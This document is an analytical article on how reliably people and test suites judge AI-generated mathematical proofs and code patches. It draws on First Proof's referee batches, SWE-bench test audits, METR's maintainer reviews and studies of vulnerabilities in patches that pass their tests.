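In First Proof, a project to test AI systems, mathematicians pose problems that they have solved but not yet published. For the first batch, in February 2026, 11 mathematicians released ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their own research and gave anyone a week to prove them. Mathematicians discussed the attempts on a message board but did not formally grade them. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers soon found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

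OpenAI's assessment changed within days. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that, based on expert feedback, at least six of its proofs had a high chance of being correct, including the one for problem 2. On 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five, as the company had concluded that the proof for problem 2 was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

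Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, appeared to solve six problems, but Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* notes that experts disagreed about one of them. Five of the seven experts consulted on that proof rated it correct. Experts were unanimous on each of the other five proofs, but only two to four were consulted on each. If only two of the seven experts, chosen at random, had judged the disputed proof, the chance that both would have accepted it would have been 10 in 21, or 48%.

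*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten problems. The organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. One system returned nothing on one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and assigned two or three referees to each solution. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June and each wrote roughly three or four reports.

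Each referee chose one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. For correctness, the important boundary is between minor and major revisions. A solution with an error or gap needed only minor revisions if the referee judged that a mathematician in the field could repair it so surely that the repair would not need review. The organisers also told referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations were. This rule guards against rejecting a correct proof because it is unpleasant to read, which ordinary refereeing permits.

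The editors combined the reports into one verdict per solution. They rated 5 essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

A solution can pass without fully answering the question. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality always holds. One passing solution proved the inequality for two families of values and disproved it for nearly all values above 1/3, which leaves many cases open. The mathematicians who set the problem had no complete answer either, but they had proved the inequality for every probability up to 10⁻⁴⁶, where the passing solution covers only its two families. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which applies the same standard to a later system, warns that the system's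 ten passes "do not mean ten complete target proofs".

### How much did the referees disagree?

Most of the disagreements that Abouzaid and colleagues describe are between neighbouring grades. On one solution to problem 1, one referee asked for minor revisions and the other found the work essentially flawless. On a solution to problem 8, the referees debated whether a gap called for major revisions or rejection. Neither dispute was about whether the solution should pass.

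*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) provides indirect evidence that the referees agreed on the failures. It tested an automated method on proofs with undisputed grades. It left out the system whose proofs had the most errors and kept only solutions that every referee had marked as needing major revisions or every referee had called essentially flawless. This left 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. The editors also failed 13 solutions from the three stronger systems, so the referees were apparently unanimous on all of them. The referees agreed less often on the top grade, which the editors gave to five solutions by those systems but every referee gave to only three.

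This is much closer agreement than Gohr and colleagues found among people marking undergraduate proofs, but the two tasks differ. Those markers chose among six marks, while judging whether a proof fails is a binary choice. Many of the failed proofs were also far from correct. Two were attempts to prove the opposite of the right answer, and several included an acknowledgement that they were incomplete.

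The referees also had advantages that a journal referee lacks. They could compare a solution with a proof that a mathematician had already written and another expert had checked, which helped them see which step ought to be difficult. No such proof exists for a new theorem. Some referees knew the problem intimately, and the author of problem 2 was clearly among them, because one referee complained that a solution didn't credit his own paper. The referees could also ask each other mathematical questions, although the organisers told them to reach their own verdicts.

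The second batch also does not measure how often the referees were wrong, because their combined verdict was taken as correct and no one later rechecked the same 39 solutions more slowly.

The third batch followed in October 2026, again with about 30 referees. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so bad writing could no longer lower a proof's correctness score (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). The best of the five systems passed on nine of the ten problems, but a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition (First Proof, 2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a pass required an average correctness score of at least 0.5, which allows for small errors that are easy to fix. An average can also hide disagreement between referees, since two scores of 0.5 have the same average as a 1 and a 0. *From Solvers to Research* advises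 against combining the second and third batches into one success rate because the problems and the scoring both changed.

### Why AI-written proofs are hard to check

Mathematicians who read the first two batches complained more about where the errors were than about how many there were. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that AI-written proofs may overstate what a cited paper establishes, or contain a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, said in the same article that some of these proofs contain mistakes that no human who understood all the words in them would make. The Fields medalist Martin Hairer said in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) that it takes "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right".

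Referees in the second batch repeatedly saw solutions that covered routine steps in meticulous detail and then passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Mathematicians writing for colleagues, by contrast, usually skip what readers can fill in for themselves and explain the difficult part at length, so a reader with limited time can use the amount of detail as a guide to what needs checking. A reader who does the same with an AI-written proof may spend hours on passages that were never in doubt.

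Such an error can take up very little text, as in one solution to problem 5. The problem asked whether a random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. The solution needed a certain property to hold for every starting point, and it cited a theorem for this. But the theorem guarantees the property only for "almost every" starting point, which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those possible exceptions. All three referees rejected the solution, but Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

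A cruder solution to problem 4 cited a theorem that does not appear in the paper it was attributed to, an earlier one by the mathematician who had set the problem. The desired result followed immediately from this theorem. A referee who takes citations on trust, as referees often do, would have found nothing wrong with the rest of the argument.

Even after somebody has found a gap in a proof, judging it can require research. In the disputed solution to problem 8, a central claim rested on two citations, one of which covered only a special case while the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They came up with some ideas but agreed that a full proof would take substantial work.

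### Does understanding make people better judges?

A referee who reads a proof comes to understand why the theorem holds, and that understanding can reveal errors that a line-by-line reading would miss. Many mathematicians would therefore object to treating referees as slow, error-prone proof checkers.

In the second batch, two solutions to problem 3 relied on a lemma described as a consequence of published work. Reviewers of one solution noticed that even a slightly weaker version of the lemma would imply a form of an open conjecture, so a short derivation from known results was very unlikely. On problem 4, a reviewer refuted two inequalities with only a scaling argument. Enlarging both shapes by a factor c multiplied one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵, and no fixed inequality of that form can hold at every scale. In both cases, the reviewers knew the subject well enough to suspect the claim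 before finding the exact step that failed.

Understanding helps readers find an error most when it conflicts with something they already know. It helps much less when the conclusion is plausible and the error lies in a long calculation, because readers have no reason to be suspicious. It can even hurt, since an expert who sees how an argument should go may fill in a missing step without noticing the gap. Specialists missed the error in Voevodsky's lemma, which looked like other lemmas that were true.

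Code reading has the same strengths and limits. Basili and Selby's readers had to work out what a program did before comparing it with its specification, and they were best at finding faults in how the program's parts fitted together. They were worse than functional testers at finding control faults, which a well-chosen input can expose even if the tester doesn't understand the code.

People can also understand a proof only if it is short enough to read. The problems in First Proof's second batch had human solutions of at most eight pages, and the AI systems could use no more than twelve. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a much longer claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November 2026. It consists of a short explanatory note and reportedly about 17 million lines of formal code. A person reading one line per second without a break would need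 more than six months to read the code.

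## How often do test suites give the wrong verdict on code?

A test suite can check a program in minutes, even one too long for anybody to read, and its verdict doesn't depend on the author's reputation. But it can still pass incorrect code or fail correct code. Some of the best measurements of these errors come from SWE-bench, because dozens of AI systems have submitted patches for the same tasks and researchers can run new tests on the old patches.

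### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The change that resolved each bug report supplies both the gold patch and the tests that the developers wrote or edited alongside it. SWE-bench labels the tests that the fix turns from failing to passing FAIL_TO_PASS, and those that pass both before and after it PASS_TO_PASS. OpenAI describes a procedure that amounts to this:

1. The model receives the bug report and the project's code from just before the fix, but not the tests.
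2. It edits the code and submits a patch.
3. The grading program applies the patch to the old code and runs both sets of tests.
4. The patch succeeds only if every test in both sets passes.

A patch that fails any test gets the same result as an empty patch, even if it passes 50 others. The tests check only the patch's behaviour, not whether the project's maintainers would merge it.

According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* by Cuadron and Gupta (2026), the median task in SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version that OpenAI released in 2024, has 50 PASS_TO_PASS tests but only one FAIL_TO_PASS test. The verdict on whether a patch fixes the bug therefore often depends on a single test, which a developer wrote with one particular repair in mind.

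### What a passing suite can and can't show

Suppose the specification asks for the median of a list of numbers, meaning the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. A programmer submits this Python function, which sorts the list and returns the item halfway along:

```python
def median(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[len(numbers) // 2]
```

| Input | Expected | Returned | Result |
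|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 | pass |
| [7] | 7 | 7 | pass |
| [5, 5] | 5 | 5 | pass |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 | 3 | fail |

The function passes the first three tests, although one of them uses a list of even length. The fourth test shows that the function is wrong, provided that the expected value is right. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help here, because the function has only one statement, which the first test already runs.

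Running more tests makes a suite more likely to catch a fault. If a fault appears on one input in 1,000 and the tests use independent random inputs, the chance that n tests all miss it is 0.999ⁿ, which is 99.7% for three tests and still 47% for 764. Good testers do better than random inputs when they think of cases where faults are likely, such as empty lists and lists of even length.

### Wrong acceptances

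HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, was for years a standard test of language models that write code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that strengthens such benchmarks by adding tests. A language model generates new inputs, a program alters them slightly to make many more, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 764 extra tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

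With the extra tests, the largest drop in a model's score was 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had. The tests also exposed defects in 18 (11%) of the benchmark's human-written reference solutions. One of these, a function for validating dates, rejected 31 December because its conditions lacked brackets. A version of HumanEval+ with 47 times fewer tests was about as effective, so the number of tests matters less than it seems from these figures.

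The models in that study are long obsolete, but *UTBoost* (2025) found the same weakness in SWE-bench. It used a language model to write additional tests and identified 36 tasks whose original tests were insufficient. The new tests rejected 15.7% of passing patches in SWE-bench Verified (92 of 584) and 28.4% in SWE-bench Lite (170 of 599). These percentages probably don't apply to passing patches in general. When later researchers applied the UTBoost tests to the four top-ranked systems on SWE-bench Verified, the systems' scores fell by only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. If 15.7% of their passing patches had failed, the scores would have fallen by about 12 points.

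Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched much harder. They distinguish code that the tests never run from code that the tests run without detecting a wrong result, as happened with the median function. To cover code that was never run, they traced which lines affect the change or depend on it, and had a language model write tests for the lines that no test reached. To catch undetected errors, they had the model write altered versions of the gold patch that were meant to be subtly wrong but still passed the existing tests. Three language models voted on whether each version behaved differently from the gold patch. Yu and colleagues then added tests to reject the faulty versions and loosened any test that rejected an equivalent one.

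The procedure strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the 500 tasks. Thirty leading systems had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of those patches failed the new ones. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

One in five accepted patches was therefore wrong, if the new tests are right. The wrong-acceptance rate is the share of incorrect patches that the original tests accepted, so it also depends on how many incorrect patches they rejected. Thirty systems each attempted 500 tasks, making 15,000 submissions, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If every rejection was correct, there were 6,143 incorrect patches, and the original tests accepted 36% of them. The models weren't shown the tests, so most of the incorrect patches that passed were presumably honest mistakes rather than programs written to satisfy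 the tests.

Some of the new rejections may be mistakes. One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but the original test tried only a password that was already text. Yu and colleagues added a test with other types of password, such as whole numbers, and 25 patches failed it. Their summary of the request doesn't mention such passwords, so the 25 patches are wrong only if a number is a legitimate password.

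*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues, who knew of this danger, inspected all 500 tasks before reporting their main results. They found 53 tasks with new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the gold patch, and they revised or removed those tests. That count is not a wrong-rejection rate, because it describes tests rather than patches. The 36% would be lower if the final tests still reject some correct patches, and higher if some of the 3,959 original failures were correct.

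In another Django task, described in *Probe to Generate* (2026), the required change affects both a function that makes text safe to display and one that processes web addresses. The developers' tests check only the first function, so a patch that omits the change to the second still passes. A reviewer who knew the two functions were connected might well have asked about the omission.

Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best system scored 45.9%, and found weak tests about as often as in SWE-bench Verified.

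### Wrong rejections

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because the tests in the original benchmark rejected too much correct work. In 2024, it had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the original tasks. The reviewers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% for this or another reason. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified all passed this screening.

Many of their tests were still faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82:

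- In 49 tasks, the tests insist on details of the implementation that a correct patch need not share.
- In 26 tasks, the tests check behaviour that the task description doesn't mention.
- The other 7 have miscellaneous problems.

In its summary, OpenAI attributes all 82 to tests that reject correct solutions, but in its detailed findings it describes flaws in the tests, the problem description or both. The first two groups alone contain 75 tasks, or 54% of those audited.

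In one task from the first group, users asked for the Python analysis tool pylint to read type annotations when it draws diagrams. The developers added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. The bug report doesn't mention the function, so a patch can solve the problem without it and still crash the tests before they check anything. In the second group, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug in a root-finding function. The developers fixed three bugs in the same change, and the tests require all three fixes.

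OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions are one reason a model would keep failing, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of all 500. If the engineers judged them correctly, that is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. The 16% is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

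A strict test can also reward a model for remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. A model that had never seen Django's later code could have written an equally good patch and failed the tests.

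A test can be both too weak and too strict for the same task. For example, it may require a particular function name but run the function on only one input. These errors don't usefully cancel out, because weak tests may raise one system's score while strict tests lower another's.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The audit began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

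OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

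The two reviews differed most on weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. OpenAI interprets the difference as a sign that the agent-assisted review was conservative. The engineers may also have been too strict, but people are plausibly better at noticing behaviour that a suite fails to test, because a test run does not reveal it.

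People reviewed only the 286 flagged tasks, so nobody knows how many of the other 445 are broken. Weak tests may be overrepresented there, because they produce passes that look normal, whereas overly strict tests produce failures for the filter to investigate. OpenAI could estimate how many broken tasks the filter missed by having engineers review a random sample of the unflagged ones.

### Do people or models write better tests?

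People wrote the tests in both benchmarks. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the accuracy of project maintainers' tests and generated tests for security, which check whether an attack on a program succeeds. Wang and colleagues collected 2,450 solutions from AI agents to 347 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Every solution worked as requested, but many were insecure. Wang and colleagues then ran the maintainers' tests and the tests they had generated on every solution.

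| | Human-written tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Secure solutions rejected, of 635 | 106 (16.7%) | 18 (2.8%) |
| Vulnerable solutions accepted, of 1,815 | 30 (1.7%) | 25 (1.4%) |

The two kinds of test missed vulnerabilities about equally often. McNemar's statistic for 30 against 25 is 0.45, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The difference in wrong rejections is much larger than chance would explain. The 95% interval for the rate of wrong rejections is 12% to 22% for the human-written tests and 1% to 5% for the generated ones, after adjusting for several solutions addressing the same task.

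One case involves markdownify, a program that converts web pages into plain text with simple formatting. It marks a level-three heading with three # characters, and it used to accept any heading level a page specified. A heading of level 9,999,999 made it write about ten million # characters, and an attacker could use a larger number to exhaust the computer's memory. The maintainers' fix treats any level above six as six, and their test requires a level-ten heading to produce the same output as a level-six one. Four AI-written solutions treat such headings as ordinary text, which stops the attack just as well, but all four fail the maintainers' test. They pass a generated test that checks only that the output stays under 1,000 characters.

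The maintainers' tests wrongly rejected 106 secure solutions, while the generated tests wrongly rejected 18. Most of the difference came from tests that demanded some detail of the original fix, which caused 68 of the maintainers' wrong rejections but only 4 of the generated tests'. The two kinds of test also missed vulnerabilities for different reasons. The maintainers' tests often tried only one input or one route through the code, while the generated tests more often replaced part of the program with a stand-in and so never ran the vulnerable step.

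One limit of the comparison is that Wang and colleagues were evaluating their own tool. They also assumed the tests were right about the 2,271 solutions on which both sets agreed, and had a language model investigate the other 179 by attacking each program. People rechecked 33 of the model's rulings and overturned two. Because only the disagreements were investigated, the true error rates may be higher. The two sets of tests also had different purposes. The maintainers wrote theirs to stop one known bug from returning to their own code, whereas Wang and colleagues told their generator to accept any defence that works.

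Tests written by people and by models seem about equally good at protecting existing code. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, undid past changes to three projects and checked whether the accompanying tests noticed. Tests that Anthropic's model Claude had written for one tool caught 288 of 298 reversals (96.6%). Human-written tests caught 342 of 350 (97.7%) in Django and 334 of 350 (95.4%) in pandas, a data analysis library. In all three projects, the tests caught only 45% to 53% of small artificial faults planted in the code that the original changes had touched. The main evidence about Claude comes from a single codebase, and reversing a fix measures only how often tests accept faulty code.

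Models write much worse tests when they have no working program to check them against. Cuadron and Gupta asked four models to write test suites from a specification alone. They ran each suite on a correct program written by the project's developers and, where they had one, on an incorrect program for the same request.

| Model | Suites that pass the correct program | Suites that fail an incorrect program | Repositories with an incorrect program |
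|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

The first column covers one request per repository, with eight suites for each. Three of the four models wrote suites that rejected the correct program more often than not. Suites that failed to run can explain only part of this, since 76% to 89% of the suites ran. The figures for incorrect programs are very uncertain because they come from so few repositories. For Claude Fable 5, the 95% interval is 1% to 29%.

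These results are very different from the 2.8% wrong-rejection rate in the security study, most likely because Wang and colleagues kept a generated suite only if it failed on the original vulnerable program and passed on the fixed one. This removed any suite that required something the fix didn't do. Cuadron and Gupta's models had no correct program to run, so their wrong guesses about what the specification meant went uncorrected.

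The same weakness appears when a model tests its own work. Cuadron and Gupta analysed 55,487 requests that ten models had completed as part of longer projects. Of all submissions, 8.6% failed the hidden tests for the request, compared with 8.3% of those that had first passed a local test run. Passing the model's own tests therefore gave almost no information about whether the code contained a mistake, probably because the same misunderstanding shaped both the code and the tests. The hidden tests were also imperfect. After rerunning doubtful cases, a model judge attributed 795 of 4,787 failures (17%) to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

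### Fuzzing, property-based testing and differential testing

Programmers have several ways to test far more inputs than anyone could write by hand. Each reduces some errors and leaves others, as the median function shows.

Fuzzing runs a program on a huge number of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes, freezes and memory errors. A fuzzer would soon give the median function an empty list, and the function would crash. It wouldn't detect the wrong answer 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], because the function returns it without crashing. Fuzzing therefore reduces wrong acceptances only for faults that cause such failures. It rarely rejects a correct program as long as the inputs are ones the specification allows. If the specification rules out empty lists, the crash isn't a fault.

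In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs to look for a violation. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularized the method with QuickCheck, released in 2000. One rule for medians is that changing the sign of every number should change the sign of the median. The faulty function breaks this rule because it returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] but −2 for [−1, −2, −3, −4]. The test exposes the fault without anyone having to know that the correct median of the first list is 2.5. Most tools then look for the smallest input that still fails, which here could be [0, 1].

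Such rules can reduce both kinds of error, because they catch faults on inputs nobody thought of and accept any program that behaves correctly, however it is written. The generated test for markdownify similarly limits the size of the output without prescribing its form. But a weak set of rules still accepts wrong programs, since a function that always returns 0 also obeys the sign rule. A rule that goes beyond the specification rejects correct programs.

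Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and reports any difference in their outputs. Comparing the faulty function with the median function in Python's standard library would expose the mistake on almost any list of even length. Differential testing is good at reducing wrong acceptances because it provides an exact expected answer for every input with very little effort.

Comparing programs with a reference can turn the reference's incidental behavior into requirements. For example, Python's own function and the submitted function raise different types of error when given an empty list. A comparison that included the type of error would count this as a failure even if the specification didn't cover empty lists. Testers can avoid some of these wrong rejections by comparing only the behavior the specification defines, or by running several independent programs and having a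 person investigate any disagreements. They also need to check the reference for errors. A comparison with HumanEval's original date validator would have failed every program that correctly accepted 31 December.

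## What do reviewers find in code that has passed its tests?

Even a strengthened test suite can reveal only the faults that somebody, or some program, thought to test for. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes enter its code, may reject a patch that has passed every test. Some of their reasons concern correctness and others don't. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two verdicts on the same patches. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

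### Tests against maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

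The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from its style. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated, from 0 to 100%, how close the patch was to being ready to merge.

METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they normally would, but to ignore missing tests, because nobody had prompted the models to write proper ones. The maintainers also had to work without continuous integration, the tools that automatically run a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change, because the patches applied to old versions of the code. METR instead told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests, so some may have looked less hard for functional faults. The study therefore measures what review adds after testing, not how well reviewers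 would do in place of tests.

On average, the share of patches that maintainers accepted was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Adjusting for the maintainers' strictness reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The models passed the tests in about 56% of attempts, so the unadjusted gap implies that maintainers accepted slightly under 40% of the patches that passed.

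The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so its large gap could reflect one person's standards. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers, although both figures are extrapolated beyond most of the data.

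The models had one attempt at each task and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The study also doesn't cover any model released in 2026.

### How much of the gap concerns correctness?

Maintainers who rejected a patch chose among three main reasons. The first was a core functionality failure, meaning the patch didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs of its own. The second was that the patch fixed the problem but broke other code. The third was code quality, which covers verbose code and departures from the project's conventions.

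METR shows the split between rejection reasons in a chart but gives no percentages in its text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found core functionality failures in more of its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul says that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code.

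The maintainers' progress ratings give a rough upper limit on how much of the gap is due to correctness. When METR counted a patch as successful if its maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. The other 11 points or so come from patches that maintainers rejected but considered nearly ready. If no patch with a functional fault was rated that highly, correctness accounts for at most 68% of the unadjusted gap. The true share is probably lower, because a patch can work and still get a low rating for being badly written. Maintainers rated about 15% of the human patches below 80%, even though their projects had once merged all of the human patches.

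Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests, which rejected about 20% of previously passing patches, suggest a smaller share. If 20% of the passing patches in METR's study were also wrong, they would account for about 11 of the 34.9 points, or a third. This evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different AI systems and maintainers may not notice every fault that a test exposes. Together, the two estimates suggest that roughly a third to two thirds of the unadjusted gap concerns correctness. Much of the rest concerns whether the project would want to keep working code as the model wrote it.

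METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller comparison, recorded every problem in a patch instead of just the main one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing library Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the human developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches, each for a different task, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

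Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. The table shows how many of those four had each problem.

| Problem | Patches that had passed the tests, of 4 |
|---|---|
| Inadequate tests written by the model | 4 |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 3 |
| Formatting, style-check or type problems | 3 |
| Other code quality problems | 2 |
| Faulty core functionality | 1 |

The reviewers estimated that fixing these four patches would take a person 26 minutes on average. Four patches are too few to establish a rate. Even if half of all passing patches were mergeable, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four were. The later study also did not penalize patches for missing tests, the most common problem here, and its reviewers were maintainers of the projects.

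### How reliable were the maintainers?

The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, without being told that these were the changes their projects had originally merged. They accepted 68% and wanted changes to the other 15 or so.

The maintainers were deciding whether to merge each patch, so the 32% they rejected shouldn't be read as correct code they mistook for incorrect. On average, they rated the gold patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable. Some maintainers may have objected to the style or applied stricter standards than the project had at the time. Some gold patches may also contain faults, as several of HumanEval's reference solutions did. Still, the result shows that one maintainer's decision is an unreliable guide to whether a patch deserves merging.

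SWE-bench's tests were selected partly because the gold patches pass them, so the gold patches' 100% pass rate isn't evidence that the tests are more reliable than the maintainers.

METR adjusts for the maintainers' strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. To see what this assumes, let q be the share of passing patches that deserve to be merged. Let r be the probability that a maintainer rejects a deserving patch, and a the probability that a maintainer accepts an undeserving one. Then

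share accepted = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a.

Dividing by 0.68 gives the correct share of passing patches that deserve acceptance (q) if maintainers reject 32% of deserving patches (r = 0.32) and accept no undeserving ones (a = 0). With 38% of passing patches accepted, q would be 0.38/0.68, or 56%. But if maintainers also accept 10% of undeserving patches, q is (0.38 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 48%. The gold patches provide an estimate of r but not of a, so the adjustment accounts for deserving patches that maintainers reject but not for undeserving ones they accept.

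The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are equally strict with deserving patches from people and from models. That might not be true, because the gold patches had already been through the project's review, and a maintainer could have recognised some of them. The adjustment can't show which rejections were mistaken, or whether the mistakes concerned function or style.

The 68% is based on 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Using those values in the adjustment would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The study also doesn't show how often two maintainers of the same project agree, because METR divided the scikit-learn patches between the two maintainers instead of having both review them all.

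METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one task (3.7%). The 95% interval extends to about 19%, and the patches weren't a random sample, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks have serious flaws.

### Vulnerabilities in patches that pass

A program can do everything its users ask and still be open to attack. Ordinary tests rarely reveal this, because they mostly check that legitimate requests work. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave the same 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that let a language model plan and carry out a series of steps. Each task involved either writing secure code or repairing a known vulnerability. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini,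 and the 1,050 attempts produced 1,030 valid results.

Each result went through four stages of checking:

1. The code had to be valid Python.
2. It had to pass the available functional checks, including any tests that came with the task.
3. A security scanner called Bandit looked for known dangerous patterns.
4. A scoring program looked for risky combinations, such as text from a user reaching a function that executes commands.

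The researchers treated a patch as a possible "silent failure" if it passed the first two stages but one of the last two flagged it. One researcher read all 252 such patches, confirmed 170 and dismissed the other 82 as false alarms. A second researcher independently judged a random 35, and for 30 of those the two agreed on whether the patch had a genuine weakness. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

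The confirmed cases are 16.5% of all valid results, and at least that share of the patches that passed the functional checks, if the confirmations are right. But this rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary programming, because Bai and colleagues chose tasks that involved security, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. The cases also overlap heavily, since 107 of the 170 came from 26 tasks on which at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness.

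Reading the code confirms a vulnerability less conclusively than a successful attack does. In 39 of the confirmed cases, the patch contained a relevant defence that the reviewer judged incomplete, and some of those weaknesses may not be exploitable in practice. The AuraForge comparison used tests that carry out attacks and found that most of the working solutions were vulnerable, which supports the general finding.

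In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection, often by keeping a dangerous function that was already in the code. In 36, it added a protection that an attacker could get around. In the other 52, it introduced a new weakness, such as a password or signing key written directly into the program. Some of the frameworks assigned a second AI agent to review the work, but it rarely flagged the problem.

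### Could a better test have caught the error?

Reviewers of passing code find faults such as failure to meet unstated requirements, damage to code the tests don't cover, security weaknesses, and fixes that treat only a symptom. These categories overlap, and some faults would be much easier to catch with tests than others.

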